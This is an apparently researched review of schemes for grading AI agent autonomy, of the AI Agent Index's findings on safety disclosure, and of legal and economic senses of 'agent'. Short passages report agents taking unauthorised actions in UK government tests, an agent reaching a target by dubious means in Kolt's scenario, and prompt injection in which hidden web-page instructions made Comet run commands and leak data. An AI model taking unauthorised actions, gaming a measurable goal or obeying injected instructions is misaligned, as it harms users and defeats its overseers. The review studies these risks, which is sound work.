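| Environment | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.47 |

Overall kappa was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial. The low figure for actions may be partly due to the way kappa corrects for chance agreement. If the individual ratings were split 80% to 20%, like the final scores, two raters would agree by chance 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Raters who agreed 78% of the time would then have a kappa of only about 0.3. But actions were also hard to rate, because developers can add tools outside AutoGen, and the relevant settings don't show them.

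Human involvement had a higher kappa, but that doesn't show that the score means much. The applications Dream Team and GraphRAG each have one sub-agent that involves a person and others that don't, yet Dream Team got the highest autonomy score for this attribute and GraphRAG the lowest. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They suggest that the answer depends on what the person is approving, which a setting in the code doesn't show.

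Reading an agent's code is safe and takes little effort, and researchers could do it for thousands of open-source projects. But it can't show how an agent behaves in an unfamiliar situation, and outsiders can't read the code of most commercial products.

### Several dimensions at once

A single scale can't show that version C acts without supervision but has no freedom to choose its steps. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, instead named four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

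- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can accomplish a goal without being told how. Version D has much more of it than version C.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which the system affects the world without a person in between. Versions C and D both pay customers directly.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which the system acts as if designed or trained for a particular quantifiable objective, as a recommender trained on total views does.
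- Long-term planning is the degree to which the system makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

This is a checklist without levels. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), an earlier edition of the catalogue by Staufer and colleagues, uses the same four properties to describe which risks are specific to agents.

In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) define agentic AI systems as ones that can pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision. They name four components: the complexity of the goal, the complexity of the environment, adaptability to unexpected circumstances, and independent execution, which is how reliably the system achieves its goals with little human help. Developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy as Feng and colleagues define it, but they can't simply choose its independent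 execution. An agent that never asks for help and usually fails would have high autonomy by Feng and colleagues' definition but low independent execution.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score each of their four dimensions from 0 to 5. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for.

| Score | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | No task in any domain |
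| 1 | One automated task, the rest under direct oversight | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | A range of tasks, with the principal ready to take over | One goal that needs a complex sequence of actions | A set of closely related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions | Breaks a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Several domains that need different abilities |
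| 4 | All tasks in certain circumstances | Balances and orders many subgoals, which may be hard in themselves | Most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | All tasks without oversight | Also interprets underspecified objectives and generates its own goals without limit | All human cognitive tasks |

The efficacy score comes from a matrix that combines how much the agent can change its environment (rows) with how consequential that environment is (columns). A simulated environment has controlled boundaries and can often be reset. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people. In a physical environment, it acts on tangible objects, and its effects may be irreversible.

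| Impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A medical system that suggests diagnoses to a doctor would be in the mediated column. If it gave the treatment itself through connected devices, it would move to the physical column and score one point higher.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine the four scores into an "agentic profile" and give four examples:

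| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo scores low on everything except autonomy because it pursues one goal in one game and can affect only that game's result. Waymo has the highest autonomy and efficacy, but it can only drive.

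Some of the scores are debatable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a 3 for goal complexity, the level for systems that break a goal into subgoals, although they say it lacks the reasoning to do this for sufficiently complex requests. They also give it a 2 for autonomy, while Dung holds that a chatbot without tools has no autonomy.

### Placing Claude Code

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel chose systems from 2025 or earlier. Claude Code, as people used it in 2026, is harder to place:

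- **Autonomy: 2, 3 or 4.** If the programmer approves each action, level 2 fits, because the principal has to stay engaged. With automatic approval, level 3 fits if the programmer still settles the important questions, and level 4 if Claude Code can finish that kind of job alone. Anthropic found that experienced users let it act without approval more often than new ones do, so no single score describes the product.
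- **Efficacy: 3 or 4.** The matrix has no column for software that directly changes other software. If a programmer reviews the code before anyone uses it, the environment is mediated, and an intermediate impact gives 3. If Claude Code can delete a live database, no person stands in between and the loss may be permanent. This is closer to the physical column, which gives 4, even though a database isn't a tangible object.
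- **Goal complexity: 4.** Claude Code can divide a large job among subagents and put the steps in order. Level 5 combines two very different abilities. Claude Code has to interpret an underspecified objective whenever someone asks it to "make the website better", but it doesn't generate its own goals without limit.
- **Generality: 3 or 4.** It handles several domains that need different abilities. Level 4 requires it to operate successfully in most human cognitive domains, and the scale specifies neither a list of domains nor a success rate.

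These choices allow twelve different profiles. A narrower description of the system would settle some of the choices. For example, "Claude Code with automatic approval, in a container without internet access" has a fairly clear score for autonomy and efficacy. Scoring generality would still require a cut-off, such as the one Morris and colleagues use in their levels of artificial general intelligence, where a "competent" system matches the median skilled adult.

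### Sorting agents by their parts

*AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* (Sapkota et al., 2025) divides systems by architecture. It uses "AI agents" for language models with tools and better reasoning, which handle jobs such as customer support and scheduling. "Agentic AI" refers to systems in which several agents collaborate, divide tasks as they go and have persistent memory. Its examples of agentic AI include research automation and robot coordination.

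Haque, Ridoy and colleagues (2026) make the same division in *Emergence of Agentic AI*, a review of 94 articles. They present agentic AI as the next stage after AI agents, with more autonomy and better planning. They acknowledge that writers often use the two terms interchangeably, but excluded articles that were only about AI agents. Their sample therefore depends on a distinction that many of the writers they reviewed may not have made.

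The division also groups together properties that can occur separately. Version D of the refund assistant is a single agent. If the shop's developer moved the parcel lookup into a second agent, the system would come closer to "agentic AI" while doing the same work. Claude Code can start subagents during a job, so it might change category partway through. Chan and colleagues avoid this problem by treating "agentic" as the adjective for "agent".

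Arunkumar and colleagues use a finer scheme, made for engineers, that sorts the literature under six headings: core components (perception, memory, action and the agent's assigned role), cognitive architecture (planning and reflection), learning, multi-agent systems, environments, and evaluation. These headings are useful for comparing designs and finding faults. If a web agent clicks in the wrong place, for example, it may have planned badly, or planned well but misjudged the position of a small button. Arunkumar and colleagues report that SeeAct, an agent for filling in web forms, sometimes invents coordinates for such buttons. The scheme doesn't rank agents, and one of its headings, evaluation, isn't part of an agent.

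Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, connect dimensions to existing tests. Their five are environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence, which means staying consistent across memory, context and intent. For navigation, one component of environmental interaction, they describe a standard measure:

```
SPL = average over trials of [ success × shortest route / max(route taken, shortest route) ]
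```

Each trial is scored 1 for success or 0 for failure. A robot that reaches its destination in half of its trials, always by the shortest route, scores 0.5 overall, the same as one that always arrives but takes a route twice as long as necessary. Even with a precise test, people still have to decide whether reliability or efficiency matters more.

### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | What it grades or sorts | Unit | Levels | Evidence needed | Agreement between raters |
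|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Division of decisions between person and computer | A task they share | 10 | How the system is operated | Not reported |
| SAE | Who drives and who takes over | A driving feature | 6 | The feature's design and operating conditions | Not reported |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's involvement | An agent with given tools and environment | 5 | Records of the agent working with a user | Not reported |
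| Mitchell and colleagues | The model's control of the program | A system | 5 | The program's structure | Not reported |
| Cihon and colleagues | Impact and oversight | An application's code | 3 on each of 5 attributes | Source code | 0.64 overall, 0.30 to 0.67 by attribute |
| Chan and colleagues | Four characteristics of agency | An algorithmic system | None | Its design, training and use | Not reported |
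| Shavit and colleagues | Four components of agenticness | An AI system | None | Its performance with little supervision | Not reported |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | A system in a given deployment | 6 on each of 4 dimensions | Its abilities, tools and environment | Not reported |
| Lassiter and Bent | Five dimensions of agenticness | A system | None | Benchmark results | Not reported |
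| Sapkota and colleagues | Single agents or collaborating ones | An architecture | 2 categories | A description of the design | Not reported |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | Components and surroundings | Parts of the field | 6 headings, unranked | Technical papers | Not reported |

Only the code inspection has a figure for agreement between raters, based on ten applications. For the other schemes, nobody knows how often two people would give the same agent the same level.

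### Treating levels as quantities

The levels in these schemes are ordinal, so they give an order but not a distance. Level 4 is higher than level 2 but not twice as high, and the step from 2 to 3 may be much smaller than the step from 3 to 4. Adding such scores is therefore risky. Summing the profiles gives Waymo 14 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13, but if generality counts double, both get 16.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't add up the ratings in an agent's profile, but each score in their efficacy matrix, apart from the top row, is the sum of 1 to 3 points for impact and 0 to 2 points for the environment. An agent with complete control of a video game therefore scores 3, the same as a robot with minor effects on the real world, which is strange for a score that is supposed to indicate risk. They call the matrix a heuristic and say that its weights may need adjusting and it could include speed, scale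 and reversibility.

Levels from different scales aren't comparable either. In a table compiled by Cihon and colleagues, level 4 can mean a car that handles its own failures, a medical robot that makes decisions under a person's oversight, or an AI system that completes day-long tasks.

### Products that span several levels

The SAE standard grades the driving feature in use, so the same car can be at level 2 on one road and level 3 on another. People who grade AI agents often grade the whole product instead. This was reasonable for AlphaGo, which did one thing in one way, but it is misleading for a product whose users can change its permissions and tools.

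Some ways of working also fall between levels. An experienced Claude Code user who watches and interrupts does more than Feng and colleagues' observer, who can only switch the agent off. Unlike their approver, this user doesn't wait to be asked. The user can also redirect the work, as a collaborator can, without doing any of it.

It helps to grade each configuration (the model, tools, permissions and environment together) and give the product a range of levels. A company could then report that its agent runs at level 2 by default and at level 4 with automatic approval. It would also need to report how often people use each setting, because a cautious default is a poor guide to the product if most users turn it off.

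### Dimensions that overlap

A profile is most informative when each score adds information the others don't. But in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's mediated environments, the agent acts on the world through a person, whose decisions can also limit its autonomy. If a bank lets its trading assistant place orders without a broker, that one change may raise the assistant's scores for both efficacy and autonomy. Directness of impact, in Chan and colleagues' list, similarly combines whether an agent affects the world with whether a person is involved.

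Suppose a researcher scores fifty agents and finds that the more autonomous ones also have higher efficacy. Part of that correlation would come from how autonomy and efficacy are defined. To find out how much, the researcher could score separately whether a person approves the action and what the action would change, then check whether agents with riskier tools get less supervision.

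## Which deployed systems count as agents, and what is known of their safety?

*Documenting Technical and Safety Features of Deployed Agentic AI Systems* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the May revision of their paper on the AI Agent Index, uses inclusion rules instead of a definition of "agent". The rules take properties from earlier taxonomies and attach thresholds to some of them.

### The inclusion rules

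A product has to meet all four agency criteria:

- Autonomy: it can do most tasks independently, although it may need the user for critical decisions.
- Goal complexity: it accepts a high-level task without step-by-step instructions and reliably makes at least three tool calls on its own.
- Environmental interaction: it has write access to a computer and chooses its own tools.
- Generality: it can handle underspecified instructions and adapt to new tasks.

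The system must also meet one of three tests of impact: public interest, meaning at least 10,000 web searches or 20,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site; a developer worth at least $1 billion; or a developer that belongs to certain industry groups or has joined certain safety agreements. Finally, it must be open to the public, need little set-up, and be capable of general-purpose tasks.

The write-access condition probably excludes more systems than the tool-call threshold does. For example, a research assistant that runs fifty searches but can't save a file would fail it. The autonomy criterion is looser than it sounds, because Staufer and colleagues equate it with level 2 of the five user roles, where the user shares the planning and the work rather than only settling critical decisions.

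Version D of the refund assistant made five tool calls about the broken mugs, but it would not qualify for the Index because it does one job for one shop and isn't on sale. If the shop had built it with Salesforce's Agentforce, the Index would cover Agentforce but not the assistant.

### From 95 candidates to 30 products

Staufer and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to search for the most significant agents. One prompt specified that they should be "actually agentic, not just AI chatbots", so the initial selection depended partly on how these models applied the word "agentic". The search produced 95 candidates, which the researchers compared with other lists and discussed with two experts on Chinese AI. When a case was unclear, they researched the product in full before deciding.

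Of the 30 products that remained, 12 are chat applications, including ChatGPT and Claude Code, five are browser agents, and 13 are enterprise platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Studio. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, or 1,350 in total.

The rules exclude specialized agents, such as legal assistants and agents that only write code, so some well-known candidates are missing, including Devin, Cursor and GitHub Copilot Agent. Claude Code qualifies because it can do general tasks, although Anthropic advertises it as a coding agent. The distinction is a fine one, since other coding agents that can run commands could presumably do general tasks too. The rules also leave out agents that AI companies use only internally, which Staufer and colleagues consider much more opaque than the products they documented.

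Even the sorting into types isn't entirely consistent. The paper discusses the product Browser Use as a browser agent, while the Index's website, *The AI Agent Index*, lists it under enterprise.

### Autonomy before and after deployment

The table gives each type's autonomy on the scale of user roles, where the user directs every step at level 1 and only watches at level 5.

| Type | Products | Autonomy level | Safety fields with no public information |
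|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 1 to 3 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser | 5 | 4 to 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise | 13 | 1 to 2 in design, 3 to 5 once deployed | 69 of 104 (66%) |

Enterprise platforms have two ratings because people use them in two stages. First, someone at the business arranges triggers, steps and limits on a visual canvas, making most of the decisions. The finished agent then starts whenever a trigger occurs, such as an e-mail arriving or a database record changing, often with nobody involved. A company that judged the platform by how closely staff supervise the design stage would badly underestimate how much the finished agent does without supervision.

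As with version C, however, a high level doesn't mean the model decides much. The researchers also rated each agent in the most capable setup a customer could readily create, so the levels reflect what a platform permits and may be higher than those most customers use.

Some chat applications fall partly outside the range given for that category. Staufer and colleagues put Claude Code at levels 1 to 4, depending on its settings, and ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4.

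The researchers found a documented way to pause or stop the agent for 20 of the 30 products. Four others (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) can run autonomously but have no documented way to stop them. On some enterprise platforms, the only option is to stop every agent at once. A shop that used agents on one such platform for both refunds and deliveries might have to halt deliveries to stop a faulty refund agent.

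### What developers publish about safety

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing, the risks the developer evaluated, internal safety results, third-party testing, benchmarks, rewards for reporting security flaws, and known incidents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries across the 30 products. Twenty-five products have no published internal safety results, and 23 have no information about third-party testing. Only nine have documented sandboxing or similar isolation.

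If a developer publishes nothing about an agent's containment, customers can't judge it, but an empty field for incidents may only mean that nothing has gone wrong or that nobody has looked. Manus, a Chinese-founded agent, has information in just one of its eight fields. It is also one of eight products with a known incident or reported security concern, so that problem is presumably all the public can learn about its safety. Benchmarks mostly measure what an agent can do.

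For 21 products, the Index found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Enterprise platforms generally leave disclosure to the business that deploys the agent. Six products identify themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, which makes them hard to tell apart from human visitors.

### Two system cards or four?

A system card is a document in which a developer reports a system's risks and how it tested for them. Many cards cover only the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues name four systems in their findings that have a card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. But in their case study of ChatGPT Agent, they count only two, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

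The website also gives the higher figure. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* lists the same four and puts 13 of the 30 agents at "frontier levels" of autonomy, so most of those 13 have no published safety evaluation of their own.

Two of the four are doubtful, though. The sample entry for Claude Code cites the system card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5, and that card has a section on misuse of agents. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use isn't among the 30 products on the website, where Google's entries are Gemini, Gemini CLI and Gemini Enterprise. A strict count of listed products with their own card would therefore include only ChatGPT Agent and Codex, which are not the same two as in the case study.

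The figures for third-party testing have a similar problem. The paper lists three products with documented testing (Claude, ChatGPT and Codex) and 23 with no information, for a total of 26. Claude Code isn't one of the three, although the paper elsewhere describes it as the only product with information in all eight safety fields. These discrepancies don't change the general finding that few developers publish tests of their agents, but exact numbers are worth checking against the entries before quoting them.

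### ChatGPT Agent, Comet and Breeze

Staufer and colleagues examined one product of each type in more detail.

| | ChatGPT Agent | Perplexity Comet | HubSpot Breeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 1 to 3 in design, 5 once deployed |
| Approval | Asks before sensitive steps, such as checkout | Carries on once the user has started it | On by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it |
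| Where it acts | A hosted virtual computer with limited network access | The open web, with no documented sandbox | Mostly the customer's own databases and tools |
| Published safety evidence | Its own system card | Research on prompt injection, but no safety evaluation of Comet | Compliance certificates, and a penetration test without published results |

ChatGPT Agent has the most safety documentation of the three. It is also the only product in the Index that cryptographically signs its web requests, so websites can verify where they came from. Its main difficulty is that it does everything from answering questions to acting on websites in one chat window, so a user may not realise which requests will lead to action.

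Comet operates with high autonomy in an environment full of text written by strangers. In 2025, security researchers showed that instructions hidden in a web page could make Comet carry out commands, and that specially made links could extract data from services the user had connected. Amazon has objected that Comet doesn't identify itself as an agent.

Breeze also reaches level 5, but it works mostly inside the customer's business, which Staufer and colleagues call a natural sandbox. This limits the harm to outsiders, but a company's customer records may be its most valuable asset, and Breeze is one of the four products without a documented way to stop them. Responsibility is also harder to assign than for ChatGPT Agent, where OpenAI supplies both the model and the scaffold. This is because HubSpot can't foresee every agent its customers will build, and the customers can't inspect the OpenAI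 models that Breeze uses.

### Why the two editions don't show a trend

The first edition, *The AI Agent Index*, described 67 systems as they stood on 31 December 2024. Its compilers used Chan and colleagues' four characteristics of agency and filled in 33 fields for each system. A comparison with the second edition seems to show rapid improvement:

| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
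| Systems | 67 | 30 |
| Published safety policy or framework | 13 (19%) | 15 (50%) |
| Published internal safety results | 5 (7.5%) | 5 (17%) |
| Some information on external testing | 6 (9%) | 7 (23%) |

But the number of systems with internal results is five in both editions. Removing 37 systems without results from the 2024 list would raise the share from 5 in 67 to 5 in 30, the same as in 2025, even if no one had published anything new.

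The 2025 rules had a similar effect. They favour large companies and widely used products, whereas 18 of the 67 systems in 2024 came from academic groups. Most of the systems with formal, published safety tests that year already came from a few large companies.

The standard for agency also changed. In 2024, a system had to be meaningfully more agentic than ChatGPT running GPT-4o. The 30 entries in 2025 include ChatGPT itself and IBM's watsonx Orchestrate, though the compilers had rejected IBM's watsonx in 2024 for falling short of the earlier standard. Only nine fields carried over unchanged.

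In the conference version of their paper, Staufer and colleagues say that some trends are still apparent across the two editions, including a rise in the rate at which new qualifying systems appear. This is probably true, but the method exaggerates the rise because the 2024 list undercounts earlier releases by leaving out systems that were obsolete by its cutoff date.

To measure a trend in disclosure, someone would have to follow the same products and ask the same questions each year.

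### What the documents can't show

The researchers used only public information and ran no experiments on the agents. They wrote "None found" when they found no information and "None" when they confirmed that something didn't exist. The 25 products without published safety results may therefore include some that their developers tested thoroughly in private. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% replied, and only four products received substantive comments.

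Documentation can also make a product look safer than it is. A help page may describe a stop button without showing that it works while an agent is halfway through a payment.

A second researcher reviewed every entry and found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields, or under 3%. This suggests that careless errors were rare, but it is weaker evidence that two people would reach the same answers independently, because a reviewer who has seen the first answer is more likely to accept it.

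The figures have already changed once. In February, the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reported 198 empty fields in the whole Index and known security incidents or concerns for five agents. The later figures are 227 fields and eight agents. The February release also ranked browser agents as the least transparent type, with 64% of their safety fields empty compared with 63% for enterprise agents. The revised figures are 60% for browser agents and 66% for enterprise agents. Browser agents have only 40 safety fields, so each field counts for 2.5 percentage points and a few corrections were enough to reverse the order. The researchers still accept corrections through the website.

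AIAgentsList.com is a directory of more than 600 products, many of which would not meet the Index's criteria for inclusion. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard collects agents' results on nine benchmarks but does not cover what their developers disclose.

Several groups have tested how agents behave since the cutoff of 31 December 2025. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reports on AIRQ, a review of 100 agents in commercial use, in which only 11% withstood a single hostile document. Coding and computer-use agents were the most exposed. The result fits the prompt injection attacks on Comet, but it comes from a news report. The percentage also depends heavily on which agents the reviewers chose and what they counted as a failure. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the UK's AI Security Institute found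 that agents from both companies took unauthorised actions in tests. Both companies rank among the best in the Index for safety reporting, so good documentation does not guarantee good behaviour.

In December, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) described a tracker that compares how leading models behave as agents. The tracker found large differences, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst. These results can help someone choose a model, but they don't show how safe a finished product is. In Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI ‘agents’* (2026), Staufer argues that safety-critical behaviour also comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies, and that testers should evaluate agents in the setting where people use them. He adds that this is very hard and that only the biggest AI companies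 currently do it.

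## Does "agent" mean a representative or an independent actor?

Lawyers and economists use "agent" for someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. An estate agent, for example, sells a house for its owner. Computer scientists and philosophers mostly use the word for something that pursues goals, whether or not it does so for anyone else. The term was already causing confusion in 1897, when a British judge, Lord Herschell, complained that no word was "more commonly and constantly abused" (quoted in Kolt, 2025, *Governing AI Agents*).

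A system can fit either description, both or neither:

| | Chooses its own steps towards a goal | Doesn't choose its own steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts for a principal** | Version D of the refund assistant, which investigates complaints for the shop | Version C, which pays the shop's refunds by a fixed rule |
| **Acts for nobody else** | *E. coli* swimming towards sugar | A rock rolling downhill |

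"Acts for" has its everyday meaning here, since the law is stricter about who can be an agent.

*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), a review of 21 peer-reviewed articles, found both senses in use. Some writers treat agentic AI as something that pursues goals autonomously, and others treat it as the agent of a particular principal. The review labels the second approach "moral agency", which adds to the confusion because philosophers use that term for the capacity to be responsible for right and wrong.

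### Agency in law

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US case law that judges often consult, defines agency as a relationship between two persons. Suppose that the shop hires a clerk to handle returns and tells her to ask a manager before refunding more than $50. Her position has four features that matter in law:

- **Assent.** The shop agreed that she would act for it, and she agreed to do so.
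- **Control.** The shop can give her new instructions or end the arrangement. It doesn't have to dictate every step, and the Restatement notes that no agent is "an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands".
- **Authority.** She has actual authority for what she reasonably believes the shop wants, which includes refunds up to $50. If she pays $80 without asking, she exceeds it. But the shop put her behind the counter, so a customer who doesn't know about the limit can reasonably assume that she may pay $80. Lawyers call this apparent authority, and it binds the shop.
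- **Loyalty.** She must act for the shop's benefit in her work, so she can't pay undeserved refunds to her friends. If she does, the shop can sue her.

Version D can do much of the clerk's job, but it hasn't agreed to anything and has no assets to pay damages. According to the Restatement, a computer program can't be a principal or an agent, and programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If version D pays $64 instead of $12, the shop has overpaid, as it would if a faulty till gave too much change.

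Kolt points out that the Restatement's words "at present" leave room for a different rule, and that it cites only one article in support. Legal scholars disagree about whether the rule should change. John Fischer argued in 1997 that the law should treat a computer like a human agent when the principal uses it like one. Anthony Bellia replied in 2001 that a relationship between a person and a bot with actual authority would not be recognizable as a principal-agent relationship.

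Simon Chesterman (2021) raises a more practical objection. A principal isn't liable for acts outside both the agent's actual and apparent authority. If software counted as an agent, a company could argue that its system had exceeded its authority, leaving the injured person with only a claim against a program. The rules would then be least useful for the most autonomous systems. Apparent authority would still protect many customers, but it wouldn't help someone who had never dealt with the company.

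### Electronic agents

US law does use the word for software in one area, electronic contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used to start an action or respond to electronic messages without human review. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew about their actions or read the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly protects contracts made through electronic agents, provided the law attributes the program's action to the person the contract would bind.

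An electronic agent can therefore bind its user without being a person, giving assent or owing loyalty. The drafters' comments on the model law describe it as a tool. It also doesn't need to choose its own steps, so an ordinary web checkout and version C both qualify.

The model law also lets customers undo some mistakes that a machine accepts but a human clerk might have questioned. If a customer types 100 mugs instead of 10 and the website gives no chance to correct the mistake, the customer can cancel the order by acting promptly and returning any goods.

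### The principal-agent problem

Economists use "agent" more broadly than lawyers. They treat a company's directors as agents of its shareholders, although the Restatement says that this relationship lacks the defining characteristics of true agency. Economists are interested in how hard it is to get someone else to do a job properly. A principal may not know how good an agent is before hiring one (hidden information) and may not see how the agent works afterwards (hidden action). Both problems matter more when the principal and agent have different interests, as they usually do.

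One remedy is to pay for results. Suppose that following up an enquiry carefully raises a salesperson's chance of a sale from 50% to 80%, but she would only take the trouble for at least $30. The shop can't see whether she does it, so it offers her a bonus, b, for each sale:

```
Careful follow-up:      0.8 × b - $30
No careful follow-up:   0.5 × b
She takes the trouble if 0.3 × b is at least $30, so b must be at least $100
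```

The bonus works without anyone watching her, but it also gives her a reason to exaggerate what the product can do, because the shop pays her for sales whether or not she is honest. The shop could check her calls, but checking costs money too. Economists call these losses and expenses agency costs.

### Kolt's argument

Kolt uses both frameworks to describe what can go wrong with AI agents, and says explicitly that the article is not about whether agency law applies to them. One example is a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months, starting with $100,000. Four familiar problems arise:

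- **Information.** The user doesn't know in advance how well the agent will cope, and may not be able to tell afterwards how it made the money.
- **Authority.** The instruction doesn't specify which methods are off limits.
- **Loyalty.** The agent should serve the user's interests and ask for consent where appropriate, but "make $1 million" leaves out most of those interests.
- **Delegation.** The agent may pass work to other agents, whom the user never chose.

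Kolt connects this to what computer scientists call the alignment problem, the difficulty of building systems that reliably pursue the goals people intend. An agent that is good at reaching a measurable target may sacrifice whatever is harder to measure. Because profit is easier to measure than ethical conduct, the online business might make money by dubious means, much as the salesperson might exaggerate.

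The usual remedies may not work on AI agents. Bonuses motivate employees, but an AI agent may not respond to financial rewards. Monitoring is difficult if the agent takes thousands of actions faster than anyone can read about them, or if its actions are hard to interpret. Fines and social disapproval deter people, but it is unclear how anyone could apply them to software. Kolt therefore proposes more visibility into how companies build and use agents, rules that divide liability among the people involved, and agents that serve society's interests as well as the user's.

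This argument is convincing about fines, but less so about the other remedies. Developers can't pay a model, but they can also shape its behaviour by rewarding it in training. The shop that deploys version D usually doesn't control that training, though, and a badly chosen reward would recreate the salesperson's problem.

Software is also easier to monitor than a clerk in some ways. The scaffold can record every tool call, and a tester can run the same complaint a hundred times. The shop could also hold every payment above $50 until an employee approves it, whereas the clerk can ignore her limit. Records of tool calls and tests show what the system did but not why, so they help more with refunds than with an open-ended task like making $1 million.

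The economic model also assumes that the agent has its own interests. But nothing suggests that version D gains by overlooking the note about the broken mugs, so a better incentive wouldn't necessarily help, though a clearer order record might.

Finally, the principal isn't always obvious. A customer talks to version D, the shop instructs it, and another company trained the model. Kolt's proposal to add society's interests makes this harder. The law already forbids a human agent from committing crimes for a principal, but an assistant that weighed the shop's interests against everyone else's would no longer be loyal to the shop in the ordinary legal sense.

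### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, but the airline refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to the page with that policy.

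Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. According to its decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this argument "a remarkable submission" because it understood the airline to be suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

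Even if the chatbot had been an agent, that wouldn't have helped the airline much, because a company is often liable for what its representatives tell customers. The decision doesn't bind other courts and isn't really about autonomy. The chatbot only answered questions, like version A of the refund assistant, so it wasn't an AI agent in the working sense.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch not to use its AI products in the store. Perplexity launched the assistant anyway and declined to have it identify itself in a way that would let Amazon block it. In November 2025, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Perplexity replied in a public statement, *Bullying is Not Innovation*, that people have a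 right to an assistant or employee who acts for them, and that its software provides the same kind of help.

A shop can turn away a customer's human assistant too, so that comparison doesn't settle the matter. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon", Courthouse News reported. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's protected systems. She defined those agents as software that can act "autonomously or semi-autonomously" and that does so on a user's behalf or instructions, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*. Her definition combined the two senses of "agent". The order never took effect because the appeals court suspended it while considering the case.

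On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the order. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges took "whoever" to mean a person. They held that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It was therefore the user who accessed Amazon. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the judges also worried that Amazon's reading would expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity access the site.

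Perplexity had compared its software to hired help, and it won because the court considered the software a tool.

Calling Perplexity's assistant a tool doesn't determine whose tool it is. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions for navigating the site, so one could argue that Perplexity is using it. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), the decisive technical fact was that only the user's browser communicated with Amazon's servers. ChatGPT Agent works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, so a court might treat it differently even if it bought the same goods with the same autonomy.

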